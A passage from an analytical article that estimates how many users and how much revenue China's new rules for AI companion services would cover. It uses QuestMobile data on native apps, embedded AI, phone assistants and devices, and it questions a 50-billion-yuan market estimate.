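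If 3% of users behaved like that, they would account for about 30% of all time spent in these apps. The real proportion is unknown, and most users of companion apps surely spend less than an hour a day. But the example shows how the Measures could cover a small share of the market's users and a considerable share of its hours, which are arguably the better measure for a law concerned with dependence.

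The two shares can also move in opposite directions. Most of the recent growth has been in assistants, and Doubao alone gained 74 million users between March and September. If companion apps had 20 million users in both months, their share would still have fallen from 4.5% to 3.7%.

### Why 446 million is not a ceiling

The Measures could apply to more than 446 million people. They cover services regardless of the software or device that delivers them, and the native apps QuestMobile counts are only one way to reach an AI character.

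The largest gap is AI inside other apps, which had 639 million users in September. For example, a video app could let viewers talk every night to a drama character that remembers what they said. The Measures would cover that feature, but the native total would include its users only if they also used a native app. Since AI social services reach people mainly through other apps, covered services may already have more users outside the native category than inside it.

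WeChat (微信), the messaging app that most Chinese people use, now has an AI called Xiaowei (小微). QuestMobile describes it as helping with social contact, errands through mini-programs and simple tools, none of which makes it a companion. But if Tencent updated Xiaowei to have a personality and ask users about their day, the change could bring more people under the measures than all companion apps together have attracted so far.

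Phone makers could do the same with their assistants. Their AI had 783 million users in September, and they are trying to get people to turn to it first. In June they agreed with WeChat to connect their assistants to the app, and they extended the connection widely in the third quarter. People now use the assistants for practical tasks, but if an assistant opened a conversation by saying that the phone's owner sounded tired, the question of emotional support would arise for a much larger audience than Doubao's.

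The native total also leaves out companions that people reach through a website on a computer, and robots and toys that work without an AI-native app. For example, QuestMobile's mobile count may miss a child who uses a talking Ultraman doll. Smart televisions are not mobile apps either, but companions could appear on them, since QuestMobile describes them as control centres for the home. QuestMobile counted 300 million active smart televisions in August, but that is a number of devices, and a whole family may share one.

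For all these reasons, the number of people using covered services could in principle exceed 446 million, although nothing suggests that it does today.

### How small is 100,000 users?

One of the triggers for a safety assessment is 100,000 monthly active users, or about one in 4,500 of the people in QuestMobile's first-quarter total. Even if only a twentieth of the 20 million users of Xingye and Talkie were in China, Xingye would have 1 million users there, ten times the threshold.

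If officials count only the people who use a companion feature, Doubao would reach the threshold of 100,000 once three in every 10,000 of its March users tried the feature. Even an experimental feature could pass the threshold quickly. The dispute over whether to count users of the whole app or only of the feature therefore matters less for the largest assistants than for one with, say, half a million users.

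A hundred small companion apps with 90,000 users each would have up to 9 million users between them, perhaps more than Xingye has in China, but none would reach the threshold. Any that opened before 15 July might therefore avoid an assessment. Nobody knows how many people use such apps. Market reports concentrate on the leaders, so the data are worst for small apps, where the threshold makes the most difference.

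### Companion apps earn little money

MiniMax earned about $19 million from Xingye and Talkie in the first nine months of 2025, about 35% of its revenue, according to its prospectus. With 20 million monthly users, that is less than a dollar per user for the nine months, or about $1.25 a year. Character.AI earned slightly more, $1.50 per user in the same year, according to 王智远's figures.

Like the user numbers, the revenue figure combines Xingye, the Chinese app, with an app for other countries. Xingye's own revenue must be lower, and only that revenue depends directly on the Chinese Measures. Maoxiang's estimated revenue of $2.27 million a year from iPhone users understates the app's total because it excludes Android phones, which most people in China use. Even several times that amount would be small for ByteDance.

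Downloads of companion apps have been falling, while Analysys names companionship as a growing field. Both can be true, because downloads count new installations and don't measure how long existing users stay. An app could attract fewer new users while its regular users became more devoted, and that kind of app would most concern the regulator.

Companies that run AI assistants have more promising ways to make money than selling declarations of love for 2 yuan, so they have less reason to accept the legal risk of doing so. Zhu finds that rising costs are pushing AI platforms to charge users, and QuestMobile's third-quarter report describes paid versions for office work, from cheap personal plans to company contracts. Doubao and Qwen kept their user numbers steady after introducing paid features.

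One estimate puts China's AI companionship market at 50 billion yuan, or about $7 billion, which looks far too high for apps alone. It is about 280 times the revenue of one of the market's best-known businesses, MiniMax's Xingye and Talkie, which comes to about $25 million when extended to a full year, including sales abroad.

The estimate also looks too high when divided among users. If all 70.3 million users of AI social services paid for companionship, each would have to spend about 710 yuan a year to reach 50 billion yuan, enough to buy about 180 of the secret files priced at 4 yuan on Xingye. If each brought in as much revenue as the average Character.AI user, the total would be about $105 million, or 1.5% of the estimate.

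Devices could account for some of the difference. The launch of a life-size robot in June may have attracted orders worth almost 1.6 billion yuan, several times a year's revenue from Xingye and Talkie. But these were orders rather than deliveries, and it would take about 32 launches of that size to reach 50 billion yuan. An estimate that also included toys, elder-care equipment and sales of related products would be easier to believe, but it would extend beyond companion apps and beyond the services that the Measures cover.
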